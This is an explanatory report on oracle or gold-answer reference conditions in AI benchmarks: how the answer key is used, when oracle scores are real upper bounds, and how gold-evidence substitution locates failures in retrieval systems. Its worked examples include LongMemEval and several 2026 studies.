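# Gold-answer reference conditions in AI benchmarks

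## What is a gold-answer reference condition?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring responses. A gold-answer reference condition is a test condition that uses information from the answer key. For example, a model might receive the exact passage containing the answer, or an imaginary chooser might always pick the right response out of ten. Researchers often score such a condition alongside the systems under test. Papers usually call it an oracle, and sometimes a ceiling or an upper bound. Its score often appears in the same table as the scores of systems that had no such help, and readers have to work out what the comparison means.

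### Items, keys and graders

An item consists of an input and a standard of success. The answer key holds each item's gold answer, the answer that counts as correct. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a response is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". A task usually needs several trials because a model's output varies between runs.

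The simplest graders compare the response with the gold answer as text, but software benchmarks can run the code instead. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its items from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code. The gold answer is the patch, or set of edits, that the project's developers used to resolve the issue. The grader applies the model's patch and runs the project's tests, so a patch can pass even if it looks nothing like the developers'. Because the gold answer and the grader are separate, either can be wrong on its own.

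An invented example helps show how reference conditions differ. Suppose a benchmark on local history asks, "In what year did the Tarnbeck swimming baths reopen after the fire?" The gold answer is 1934. The town's digitised archive has thousands of pages, and the gold evidence is one paragraph of a 1935 council report, which annotators have marked as sufficient to answer the question. A newspaper story elsewhere in the archive reports that the council voted in 1932 to rebuild, which makes 1932 a plausible wrong answer.

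A system for such questions would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever searches the archive for a handful of passages and a reader, which is a language model, answers from them. To find out what the retrieval system achieves, testers compare it with a simpler system, called a baseline. A common one is the no-evidence baseline, which is the same model's score when it is given only the question. A model that answers "1934" under that condition either retained the fact from its training or guessed correctly.

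### The moment of use

The retrieval system just described is a deployable system, meaning that it uses only information it would have in real use. A reference condition uses information that would not exist or would not be accessible when somebody needs the answer. The system would have the Tarnbeck archive at that point, but not the annotators' mark on the council report, because nobody marks the right paragraph for a question that a visitor is about to ask.

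Jimenez and colleagues make the same distinction in their own benchmark. In one setting, they give the model the files that the developers' patch edited. They describe this setting as less realistic because an engineer starting work on the issue may not know which files need changing. The files are ordinary parts of the project, but the benchmark uses the answer key to select them.

A supposedly deployable system can unintentionally become, in part, a reference condition if it retrieves information that would not exist yet in real use. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) studied code completion, where a model writes the body of a function from its name, its description and the surrounding code. Many benchmarks for this task delete a function from a finished project but leave in place the tests and other code that call it. A retriever can then find that code, which in real work would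 not have been written yet.

The opposite mistake is to treat information as an answer key when it is in fact available in use. For example, a person trying combinations on a lock learns immediately whether each one is right, and a sudoku program can check its own grid against the rules. A method that relies on such a check is deployable, but no such check exists for the Tarnbeck question.

### Five ways to use the key

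The most direct use is to send the gold answer itself, "1934", to the grader as though a model had produced it. A teacher does the same when running a correctly completed answer sheet through the marking machine before an exam. Harbor, the software that runs a benchmark of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, has a built-in "Oracle agent" that copies each task's stored solution into the test environment and executes it. The run tests the grader and the environment, not AI ability.

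With gold evidence, the key supplies material and the model still has to produce the answer. The reader receives only the Tarnbeck question and the paragraph from the council report. It can still fail, for instance by giving 1935, the date of the report. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares this condition with three others, in which the model is given the question alone, the full text, or the passages that a retriever found. The scoring and the way the model generates its answers are the same in all four. Gold evidence need not come from annotators. Ma and colleagues let an agent read the finished function and then choose which other code to give the completion model. The completion model never receives the function itself, and a filter removes any passage that copies or paraphrases it.

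The key can also supply feedback on whether an attempt was right. Suppose a model answers "1932". A program compares this with the key and asks for another attempt. The model then answers "1934", which matches the key, and the loop stops. Had the first attempt been "1934", the loop would have stopped there, so the model could not have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this arrangement in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, as part of research on self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own work. Their practical objection is that somebody who already has the correct answer has little reason to run a model on the problem.

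A tester can also use the answer key to choose the best among several models or responses. If three models answer the Tarnbeck question with 1932, 1934 and 1929, the tester counts the item as correct because one of the three matches the key. Over a whole benchmark, this gives the any-correct score, the share of items on which at least one of several recorded responses is correct.

A real router is a program that sends each question to one of several models, and it must choose the model before it sees any response. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) therefore separates the any-correct score from the best expected score achievable by choosing one model per item in advance. This report calls the second score the single-choice ceiling. Suppose that over many runs the three models get the Tarnbeck year right 30%, 60% and 20% of the time. A chooser who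 knew these odds would always pick the second model and be right 60% of the time. If the models succeed and fail independently, at least one is right in 1 − (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8) of runs, or about 78%. Researchers have used the word "oracle" for both scores.

The least noticeable way to use the key is to choose settings or checkpoints by their test results. Suppose the Tarnbeck retriever can return either five passages or twenty, and it ranks the council report eleventh, so only the larger setting includes it. The testers run both settings on the whole test set and report whichever scored higher. The key determines one setting for all the questions without giving the reader information about any single one, so it helps only a little on each. This can still raise the reported score, because the setting was chosen for doing well on those same questions. The usual safeguard is to choose on a validation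 set, a separate group of items reserved for such decisions.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) deals with this practice for hyperparameters, the settings that determine how a model trains. It also arises with checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) uses the term "oracle bonus" for the gain in test score from choosing the checkpoint that did best on the test set instead of the one that did best on validation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a milder variant. In domain generalization, a classifier might be trained on photographs and tested on sketches, and the paper's oracle method chooses hyperparameters using a held-out portion of the sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this method among their selection methods but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

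The statement "the oracle got the Tarnbeck question right" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the grader accepted the string "1934", that a reader found the date in a paragraph, or that one of three models happened to answer correctly. Two meanings can even appear in the same table. In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), the "oracle result" is a human-written summary, scored as if a system had produced it, while the "oracle retrieval context" is the set of relevant passages, from which a model must still write its own summary.

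Some reference conditions are hybrids that use the answer key for only one stage of an otherwise deployable system. In *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026) study systems that pick an algorithm for each problem in two steps, first a family of algorithms and then a member of it. A common way of scoring these systems uses the real selector for the first step, then credits the best member of the chosen family for the second, using recorded results as the answer key.

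### What the conditions are for

Researchers run reference conditions for three purposes: to bound what other systems could achieve, to locate failures, and to check the benchmark itself.

*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how a reference condition can serve as an upper bound. The setting is image classification in which a rule selects some of several candidate views of a picture. An oracle selector uses the correct label to choose the views and "is not a method". Its accuracy is the best that any rule could achieve by selecting the same number of views from the same candidates, so it measures how much better selection could do. An upper bound requires a stated class of systems like this one, because it is a score that no member of the class can exceed in expectation. Many reference conditions come without a class for which this holds.

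Researchers can also use a reference score to express a small gain as a fraction of the possible gain. This recovered fraction is the system's gain over a baseline divided by the reference condition's gain over the same baseline. If a baseline scores 40, a new system 46 and the reference condition 70, the system has gained 6 of a possible 30 points, so its recovered fraction is one fifth.

A reference score does not have to be a maximum to help locate failures, as long as the rest of the set-up stays the same. If the full retrieval system misses the Tarnbeck question but the reader answers it correctly from the council report, the retriever probably caused the failure. If the reader fails even when given the report, better search alone would probably not have helped. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) uses gold evidence this way to test reasoning without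 the variability of retrieval or the clutter of a long input. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* treats its gold-evidence condition as an empirical reference and does not claim that it is a bound.

Checks of the benchmark itself mostly use the submitted gold answer. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, meaning a known working output that passes all the graders, because it proves that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. Harbor has new users run the stored solutions first to test the installation. This check would expose a grader that rejected "1934" because it expected a full date. But if the annotators had misread the report and entered 1935 as the gold answer, the grader would accept 1935 and the check would pass without exposing the error.

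### Where the names come from

The term "oracle" entered computing through Alan Turing, who in his doctoral dissertation of the late 1930s imagined a machine that could consult a black box for answers that no ordinary computing machine could compute. Complexity theorists still use oracles in this sense, to study what else would become easy if one kind of problem could be solved in a single step. Statisticians adopted a more limited version. In 1994 David Donoho and Iain Johnstone compared their estimators with the performance possible with the help of an oracle that reveals the best settings for estimating a quantity, but not its true value. Choosing hyperparameters by test results is similar.

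The use of "oracle" to mean a perfect choice came from research on language and speech. Many systems in that field produce an n-best list, which ranks their n most likely outputs. In *Neural Reranking for Named Entity Recognition* (2017), the oracle score is the result of always picking the best candidate on the list, which indicates how much a better ranking could gain. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) applies the same idea to a group of classifiers, with an "Oracle" combiner that is correct when at least one of them is. According to *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Shnitzer and colleagues introduced the oracle router to language model research in 2023.

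"Oracle" has a different meaning in software testing, where it is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. In a benchmark, that is the grader. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews attempts to use language models as test oracles. Both meanings now appear in AI evaluation. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses "evaluation oracle" for a benchmark's scoring code, so an oracle failure there is a grading error, whereas a failure of Harbor's Oracle agent means that a stored solution did not pass.

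"Virtual best solver", a rival term, comes from algorithm selection, where Zhang and colleagues trace its use as an upper bound to work from 2008. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) treats it as a synonym of "oracle selector" and pairs it with the single best solver, the one algorithm that performs best overall. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) describes two ways to realise a virtual best solver, either with a perfect selector or by running every algorithm in parallel. Anyone with enough computers can do the second if they can recognise a correct solution.

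"Topline" is the counterpart of "baseline". Entrants in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019* (2019) had to build speech synthesisers without any text, while the organisers' topline system was trained on transcriptions. That help came during training, and the same topline would be an ordinary deployable system for a language with plentiful transcriptions. "Skyline" looks like a similar coinage, though its first use is hard to trace. "Ceiling" needs the most care because it implies a limit even if nobody has established one. It can also be confusing when lower scores are better. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) uses "ceiling" for the lowest word error rates obtainable from lists of candidate transcripts, which are numerically a lower bound.

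## When is such a score an upper bound?

A reference score is an upper bound when it is the maximum over a stated set of options and every competing system has to choose from that set. Suppose a search of the Tarnbeck archive returns ten passages and a selector may pass any three of them to the reader, which allows 120 combinations, ignoring order. Each combination has some probability of leading the reader to a correct answer, and the reference score is the highest of these probabilities. No selector working with the same ten passages and the same reader could beat that score in expectation. This needs no experiment, because a maximum is at least as large as every member of its set. The same argument gives bounds on choosing among models or finished answers.

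### Where gold evidence stands

A gold-evidence score has a different relation to the maximum. Call the text that a reader receives along with the question its context. Write p(c) for the chance that a particular reader answers the Tarnbeck question correctly from context c, and write g for the paragraph from the council report. Testers measure p(g). The reader's best possible score is the largest value of p(c) over all the contexts it could receive, and g is only one of them, so

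p(g) ≤ max p(c).

The annotators did not search for the text on which this reader does best. The reader might score higher if the gold paragraph included its page heading or were paraphrased more plainly. The gold-evidence score is therefore a lower bound on the reader's best possible score. The same is true for a whole benchmark, because its score is an average over items.

Taking the maximum score over every possible text would give an upper bound, but a trivial one, because some texts simply state the answer. Any competent reader would score close to 100% on texts like "The Tarnbeck baths reopened in 1934". *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) came close to running this experiment. For its mathematics problems, the shortest document given to models contained only the final answer, and the four models in its baseline table scored between 89% and 97% on it. The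 missing points reflect problems with copying, formatting and grading, and don't measure how well a search system could do.

Papers often claim bounds that the inequality does not support. *L-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves passages only when the model seems uncertain, treats three of its comparison conditions as bounds. It calls the gold paragraph "the theoretical upper bound", and it presents retrieval on every question as the accuracy ceiling for methods that retrieve selectively and the no-evidence baseline as the lower bound. None of these bounds has to hold. A model may do better with the gold paragraph and its neighbour than with the gold paragraph alone. A selective method can beat retrieval on every question by skipping passages that would have misled the model, and misleading passages can push a score below the no-evidence baseline.

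*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* uses the more careful phrase "empirical upper bound". Its gold passages led to coverage scores of 64.6 and 61.8, higher than those of the other retrieval methods in the comparison, with the number of passages and the output length held constant. The bound is "empirical" because it rests on that comparison, so a new method could still exceed it. Much higher coverage was possible, since the human-written summary answered over 90% of the sub-questions.

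Sometimes a metric's definition guarantees an upper bound. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) counts the share of questions for which a retriever found every annotated fact. That share is an upper bound on what the paper calls faithful joint accuracy, because an answer cannot be faithfully based on facts that the reader model never received. It does not bound ordinary accuracy, because a model can also answer from memory.

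### Why extra information should not hurt

The belief that nothing can beat the right evidence has a respectable basis in decision theory. In a 1967 paper, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. Let U(a) be the payoff from giving answer a. Someone who answers immediately gets the largest available value of E[U(a)], the expected payoff. Someone who first observes a piece of evidence e can choose a different answer for each possible e. They could also ignore e and answer as before, so having the choice cannot make them worse off on average:

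E[max over a of E[U(a) | e]] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

For example, suppose an ideal reader gives 1934 a probability of 0.6 and 1932 a probability of 0.4, and earns one point for the right year. Answering at once earns 0.6 points on average. If the reader first sees a document that names the right one of the two years 80% of the time, following it earns 0.8 on average. If the document were right only 55% of the time, following it would earn 0.55, so the ideal reader would answer 1934 whatever it said and still earn 0.6. The guarantee holds only on average, because even the better document will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

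Good's proof assumes that the evidence takes no resources to obtain or use, that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that it then gives the best answer according to those beliefs. Under these assumptions, an ideal reader with the whole archive and the annotators' mark on the right paragraph would do at least as well as one with the marked paragraph alone. This makes the theorem hard to use in defence of a gold-evidence bound.

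Training does not guarantee that a language model weighs evidence correctly or ignores what is useless. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the memory of chat assistants, shows how far short real models fall. It has 500 questions about things that a user mentioned in earlier conversations. The evidence for one question can be spread across as many as six sessions, and it often comes up only in passing. For instance, a user might reveal a recent car purchase by asking for help with insurance. Thirty of the questions have a false premise, and the right response to these is to say that the history does not contain the answer.

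The benchmark has two standard settings, which mix the evidence sessions with unrelated ones. The smaller, LongMemEval-S, has a history of about 115,000 tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments that models read). The larger has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. Wu and colleagues also tested models in an oracle setting with only the evidence sessions.

Given only the evidence sessions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 87.0% of the questions correctly. Given the full LongMemEval-S history, it answered 60.6% correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and all five models lost at least 30% of their score. The full history included all the same evidence sessions, so an ideal reader that could recognise the evidence would have scored the same in both conditions.

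This sensitivity to extra text helps explain why gold-evidence conditions so often score highest, since they remove a lot of text that the reader would have handled badly. But a reader that extra text can harm may also do better with a different selection, order or wording of the evidence.

### Two systems that beat their reference

*Thought-Retriever* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that did better than the paper's own oracle. The system stores "thoughts", short summaries that a language model writes after answering earlier questions. For a new question, it retrieves both thoughts and raw chunks of the source text. In one task, the model had to write a research paper's abstract from the rest of the paper, excluding the conclusion. The score was ROUGE-L F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording the output shares, in the same order, with the real abstract.

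For the reference condition, Feng and colleagues compared every chunk of the source with the gold answer and gave the model the chunks with the most overlap. Both conditions used the same model, Mistral-8x7B, to write the output and had the same limits on context length.

| Task | Cases | Gold chunks | Thought-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of one paper | 100 | 0.278 | 0.290 |
| Combined abstract of five papers | 30 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
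| Related-work section | 30 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Government reports | 100 | 0.255 | 0.232 |
| News events | 30 | 0.245 | 0.238 |

Feng and colleagues call the oracle a theoretical upper bound and the result counter-intuitive. The result is less surprising given that the oracle could choose only raw chunks, while Thought-Retriever could also use generated summaries. A summary can fit material from several chunks into the space of one, which is how Feng and colleagues explain the gain. The oracle was also not the best choice of raw chunks. It scored each chunk separately, so several of its picks might repeat the same point, and no annotator had checked that together they were enough to write the abstract.

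The gold answers may also have leaked into Thought-Retriever's memory. Feng and colleagues filled the memory by asking the system practice questions. One of their two ways of writing these questions was to have a language model generate them from the paper's title and abstract. In the single-paper task, the abstract is the gold answer. If such questions helped build the memory for that task, some of the abstract's content may have reached the thoughts, which would make Thought-Retriever itself partly a reference condition.

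In the second case, Haley, Pickett and colleagues (2025) reported in *SOTA on LongMemEval with RAG*, a blog post from the company Emergence, that the company's internal memory system answered 86.0% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 82.4% when given only the evidence sessions (the oracle condition). They concluded that retrieval methods had largely solved the benchmark, even surpassing oracle performance, and that the benchmark must be missing important aspects of memory.

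The two scores may well come from the same reader, because the post names one version of GPT-4o as the model for every result unless it states otherwise. The prompts may have differed, though. The oracle run repeated the company's ordinary full-history set-up with fewer sessions, while EmergenceMem Simple, a related system that the post describes in detail, prompted the model to reason step by step before answering. The post leaves the design of the 86.0% system to another article, so it doesn't establish whether the prompts matched.

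Prompts affect these scores a good deal. GPT-4o scored 63.8% on the full histories in Haley and colleagues' run and 60.2% in an earlier run by Zep, a rival memory company. Haley and colleagues attribute the 3.6-point difference to prompting, and it is as large as their system's lead over the oracle. Wu and colleagues had already tested GPT-4o on the evidence sessions with a plain prompt and with Chain-of-Note, in which the model takes notes on the material before it answers. It scored above 86.0% with both.

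| Who ran it | What GPT-4o received | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haley and colleagues | Evidence sessions only | Same set-up as the full-history run | 82.4% |
| Haley and colleagues | What the internal system supplied | Described elsewhere | 86.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Evidence sessions only | Plain prompt | 87.0% |
| Haley and colleagues | Evidence sessions only, one at a time | Collects relevant facts, then answers | 88.6% |
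| Wu and colleagues | Evidence sessions only | Chain-of-Note | 92.4% |

The scores with evidence sessions alone span ten points. The Emergence system scored above the lowest and below the other three, one of which (88.6%) appears in the same blog post. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 82.4% was not a ceiling for GPT-4o on these questions, but much weaker evidence that the company's retrieval supplied something better than the evidence sessions.

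The breakdown by question type supports this. Going by the published percentages, the Emergence system answered 430 questions correctly and the oracle run answered 412. Questions about dates and durations account for 12 of the 18 extra correct answers, and questions that call for a response tailored to the user's preferences account for five. The oracle run answered two more questions correctly about facts that had changed over time. Working out dates and tailoring a response depend heavily on what the model does after it has the evidence, and a better prompt would be expected to help at that stage.

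### Which explanations hold up

Chance and grading errors could account for part of a gap this small. If the two runs were independent samples, 3.6 points on 500 questions would be about one and a half standard errors, which is not strong evidence of a real difference. Both runs used the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably lower, but calculating it would require the results for each question. Wu and colleagues found that the benchmark's grader, a version of GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, so disagreement could affect up to 15 answers in 500. Random errors would affect both systems about equally, but a grader that favoured fuller answers would favour a system that reasons aloud if that system gave fuller answers, as it may well do.

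Incomplete annotation is a bigger risk in software benchmarks, where it is hard to say in advance which code a task requires. *ContextBench* (2026) contains 1,136 tasks like those in *SWE-bench*, each with a gold context made up of the code that expert developers judged necessary. The developers started from the accepted patch and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. To check each gold context, the researchers gave GPT-5 the annotated code and nothing else from the project, and had it write five patches. They counted the context as sufficient if at least one patch passed the official tests.

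This is a sensible check on whether a solution is possible, but it doesn't show that the reader will usually succeed. If GPT-5 had a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of five would pass with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most such contexts would count as sufficient, yet a one-attempt test on them would give a score of only 20%. A system that found more helpful code could beat that score. Some contexts may never have passed. After three failed rounds with different annotators, the annotators compared their versions and agreed on a final one, reasoning that some tasks may be too hard for the model.

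*ContextBench* does not claim that its gold contexts are the smallest possible, and it acknowledges that other code may also be useful. To test how much the annotation depends on the particular patch, the researchers took 82 tasks with more than one working patch and traced a separate gold context from each patch. The contexts for the same task overlapped by 95% on average (shared code divided by all the code in either). This suggests that small variations in the patch have little effect on the gold context, but the patches were equivalent in meaning, so the test provides less evidence about fixes that take a quite different approach.

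Gold passages may also be too short. Bianchi and colleagues made three versions of each gold document, each containing the one before. For questions from real Google searches, the small version was the sentence with the answer, the medium one was its paragraph, and the large one also included up to four paragraphs on either side. When they hid the gold document among about 20,000 tokens of related but useless text, all seven models did worse with the small version. The small version's position in the input also mattered more.

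The effect disappeared without the surrounding distractors. On the search questions, GPT-4o scored 70% with the single sentence and 74% with the large version, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 86% to 80%. Bianchi and colleagues regard such differences as ordinary variation. The length of the gold passage is therefore a poor explanation for a system outscoring the reference condition when that condition supplies the gold evidence alone. It is a plausible explanation when the passage sits among distractors, because a retriever that returns whole sections then has an advantage over a reference built from single sentences. It does not explain the Emergence result, since the *LongMemEval* oracle already supplies complete sessions.

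Some exceptions involve text that is irrelevant to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues reported in "The Power of Noise" (2024) that adding randomly chosen documents to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%, while adding documents that a retriever ranked highly but that lacked the answer lowered it. If adding random text to the gold document improves the score, the gold document alone cannot be the reader's best context, even when the annotation is perfect. The study used small models that are now old.

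Later work has found that the effect is far from general. "Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp" (2024) tested eight models on several kinds of noise and found that some kinds helped and others hurt. The *LongMemEval* results are also a reason for caution, because adding filler sessions unrelated to the questions lowered every model's score. However, these sessions added much more text than the random documents did.

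Of these explanations for the Emergence result, the prompt has the most support. Wu and colleagues found that combining Chain-of-Note with a structured format for the retrieved material raised accuracy by up to ten points even when retrieval was perfect. The benefit depends on the reader model, so a gold-evidence score is specific to one model and one reading method. With the evidence sessions alone, Chain-of-Note raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 74.4% to 84.8%, left the 8B version at 71.0%, and slightly lowered the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 Mini.

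### A different metric can have a different maximum

A reference can be the maximum on one metric but not on another. Suppose a patient's X-ray shows one abnormality, and a model has drafted two reports. Report A mentions no abnormality, so it makes one error. Report B mentions the real abnormality and two that are not there, so it makes two errors. Someone using the answer key to choose the report with the fewest errors would choose A, even though only B mentions the real abnormality.

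F1 leads to the opposite choice. It combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Report A has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. Report B has one true positive and two false positives, so its F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. An oracle that minimises errors therefore picks Report A, which has the lower F1, and a simple system that always preferred the longer report would beat it.

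Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the oracle reference in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* as "diagnostic, not deployable or an F1 upper bound". They drew 32 reports per chest X-ray from each of 13 model configurations and compared them with the key on 14 possible findings. The oracle chose the report with the fewest errors. On average, an error-free report was available for 63.8% of the images in one dataset and 70.5% in the other. On about half of the images, one of their deployable selection rules missed a report with fewer errors, so better selection was possible.

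Choosing the report with the highest F1 for each patient would not fully solve the problem. Many benchmarks pool the counts from all patients before computing F1, so the best choice for one patient depends on the results for the others. Suppose the remaining reports contribute nine true positives and no errors. The pooled F1 is 18/19, or 0.95, with report A and 20/22, or 0.91, with report B, so A is now the better choice. In general, switching from A to B adds 2 to the numerator and 3 to the denominator, which raises the pooled F1 only if it is below two thirds.

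Zhao and colleagues also found that an ordering guaranteed on one score did not hold on another. Their selection rules maximised a score designed to approximate F1. One version had to choose a combination of findings that appeared in one of the 32 reports, while another could choose any combination. Allowing any combination could never lower the approximate score, by the same argument as for the Tarnbeck passages.

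On the smaller dataset, a rule meant to raise the average of the F1 scores for each finding raised it by 0.044. It also increased the number of findings per report from 1.1 to 9.8, and the pooled F1 fell by 0.221. The mathematical guarantee held throughout, but it applied only to the approximate score.

### What a bound must hold fixed

One condition can bound another only if both use the same reader, prompt, metric and items, and draw on the same class of allowed inputs. In the Emergence comparison, the prompts may differ. The ranking of the two X-ray reports depends on the metric, and Thought-Retriever draws on a wider class of inputs than its oracle.

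Readers can easily overlook differences in the set of items. In a separate pilot, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the complete text of short chat histories for 97 of their questions, and it scored 91.8%. It scored 87.0% on all 500 questions when given only the evidence sessions. The two scores come from different samples of questions and different histories, so the gap doesn't show that extra conversation helped the model.

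The class of inputs is usually the hardest of the five to match. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compares a reader that receives every gold article plus 20 distractors with one whose retriever must search all 609 articles in the collection. Both conditions use the same prompts, models, scoring code and 50 questions. All three models did better when given the gold articles than when the retriever returned 100 passages or fewer. The paper states that this is "not a pool-matched comparison". It measures how much performance drops when the system must search the whole collection instead of being given the right articles, but it does not identify the best score available from either pool.

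Matching all five makes a comparison fair, but the gold score is an upper bound only if no other context would give a higher expected score. If the task is to choose three passages out of ten, testers could run the reader many times on each of the 120 combinations and estimate the best expected score directly. They could not do this for every way of selecting, ordering and summarising the Tarnbeck archive. They would need some other argument that the gold paragraph is at least as good as every alternative, and no general argument of that kind exists for a fixed language model. They can report the score of a named reader, with a named prompt, on the gold evidence, and whether any other system they tried under the same terms did better. Even many failed attempts to find a better context would not prove that the gold score is an upper bound, though one reliably better context would disprove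 it.

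## What does supplying the right passage or file reveal about a system?

Researchers who use gold evidence to locate failures usually rely on stage substitution. In a multi-stage system, they replace one stage's output with the gold output, leave the other stages unchanged, and run the same items again. The rise in the score measures how much that stage's errors had lowered it.

### Why the costs do not add up

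Suppose the retriever finds the gold evidence for 70% of questions, and the reader answers 80% of questions correctly when it has the evidence and none when it doesn't. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the system answers 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions correctly. Perfect retrieval would raise this by 24 points to 80%, while perfect reading would raise it by 14 points to 70%. These gains add up to 38 of the 44 points the system is missing. The other 6 points come from questions that need both improvements, because the retriever misses the evidence and the reader would fail even with it.

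| Out of 100 questions | Reader would succeed | Reader would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever succeeds | 56 | 14 |
| Retriever fails | 24 | 6 |

The missing six points come from questions on which both stages fail. Answering these questions requires repairing both stages, so the points are credited to whichever stage the testers repair last. Repairing retrieval adds 24 points if done first and 30 if done second, while repairing reading adds 14 or 20. Retrieval therefore accounts for 55% or 68% of the shortfall, depending on the order. Averaging over both orders gives 27 points to retrieval and 17 to reading. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the system makes it the true split.

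In practice, retrieval and reading failures are rarely independent, because a question that is hard to search for is often hard to answer too. If all 20 of the reader's failures fell among the 30 questions that the retriever misses, the system would score 70%, and a perfect reader would not raise the score. Someone who tested only the perfect reader might conclude that the original reader was flawless. If no failures overlapped, the system would score 50%, and the gains of 30 points from a perfect retriever and 20 from a perfect reader would add up to the missing 50.

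Most studies supply gold evidence but cannot supply a perfect reader. The gain from gold evidence is still the minimum share of the shortfall due to retrieval, and the shortfall that remains is the maximum share due to reading. If the gain is larger than the remainder, as in the example (24 versus 20), retrieval accounts for more of the shortfall than reading does, whichever is fixed first. This rule assumes that there are only two stages and that gold evidence never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

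### Retrieval against reading

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, from October 2026, passes this test on its 50 news questions. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. The model had to answer and cite the supporting lines, given either all the gold articles or ten retrieved passages of 256 tokens each.

| Model | Gold articles present | Ten retrieved passages | Gain | Remaining shortfall |
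|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 34 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 34 | 22 |

A likely reason is that the retriever's ten passages included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Similarity search tends to return several passages about the most prominent part of a question and miss the rest. Still, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, so it must often have relied on partial evidence, memory or luck. The worked example excluded such successes, but they are common in real systems.

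The gold condition also supplied whole articles, in an input of about 241,000 characters, while the retrieval condition supplied short extracts without the surrounding text. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing complete articles. But the gold condition also gave the reader far more text to process, which could have lowered its score and made the loss from imperfect retrieval look smaller than it was.

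The instructions also mattered. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to give an answer, without citing lines, it scored 68% with both the gold articles and 200 retrieved passages. The measured loss from retrieval disappeared, partly because the gold score had dropped by 14 points.

A second test in the same paper gave both conditions the same pool of 11 scientific papers per question. Five models did better with the full papers than with a few retrieved paragraphs, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on only 38 answerable questions. There is good evidence that ten retrieved passages are too few for questions that combine several facts, but it doesn't establish that retrieval is the bottleneck for simpler questions or with better retrievers.

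### Swapping a single passage

*TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) changed much less between conditions. Its system searches all of English Wikipedia, split into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, and passes the best three chunks to a small reader model, Qwen3.5-4B. For each question, a language model read the Wikipedia page that the benchmark cites and quoted the fragments that support the reference answer. A program then looked for those fragments in the stored chunks and in the reader model's input.

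For 715 questions, a single stored chunk held every fragment of the evidence, but the reader's input lacked that evidence. Hua and colleagues kept the first two chunks of the input and replaced the third with the one that held the evidence. Accuracy on these questions rose from 49.1% to 78.5%. The reader correctly answered 226 questions it had previously gotten wrong and missed 16 it had previously gotten right.

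The new chunk might have helped simply because it came from the right page. To check this, Hua and colleagues swapped in another chunk of similar length from the same page for the 667 questions where they could do so.

| Questions answered correctly | Original third chunk | Other chunk, same page | Evidence chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (454) | 242 | 265 | 341 |
| NQ-Tables (56) | 28 | 27 | 41 |
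| SimpleQA (157) | 69 | 61 | 140 |
| All (667) | 339 | 353 | 522 |

Overall, the control chunk, a different chunk from the right page, added only 2.1 points, so the passage itself accounts for nearly all of the effect. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from real Google searches, the control chunk produced 23 of the 99 extra correct answers, but on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it did slightly worse than the original chunk.

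The baseline of 49.1% looks high for questions whose evidence was missing. Some answers could have come from the reader's training or from the other chunks. The search for fragments also required exact matches, and under a looser comparison, the evidence had already reached the reader for 93 of the 715 questions.

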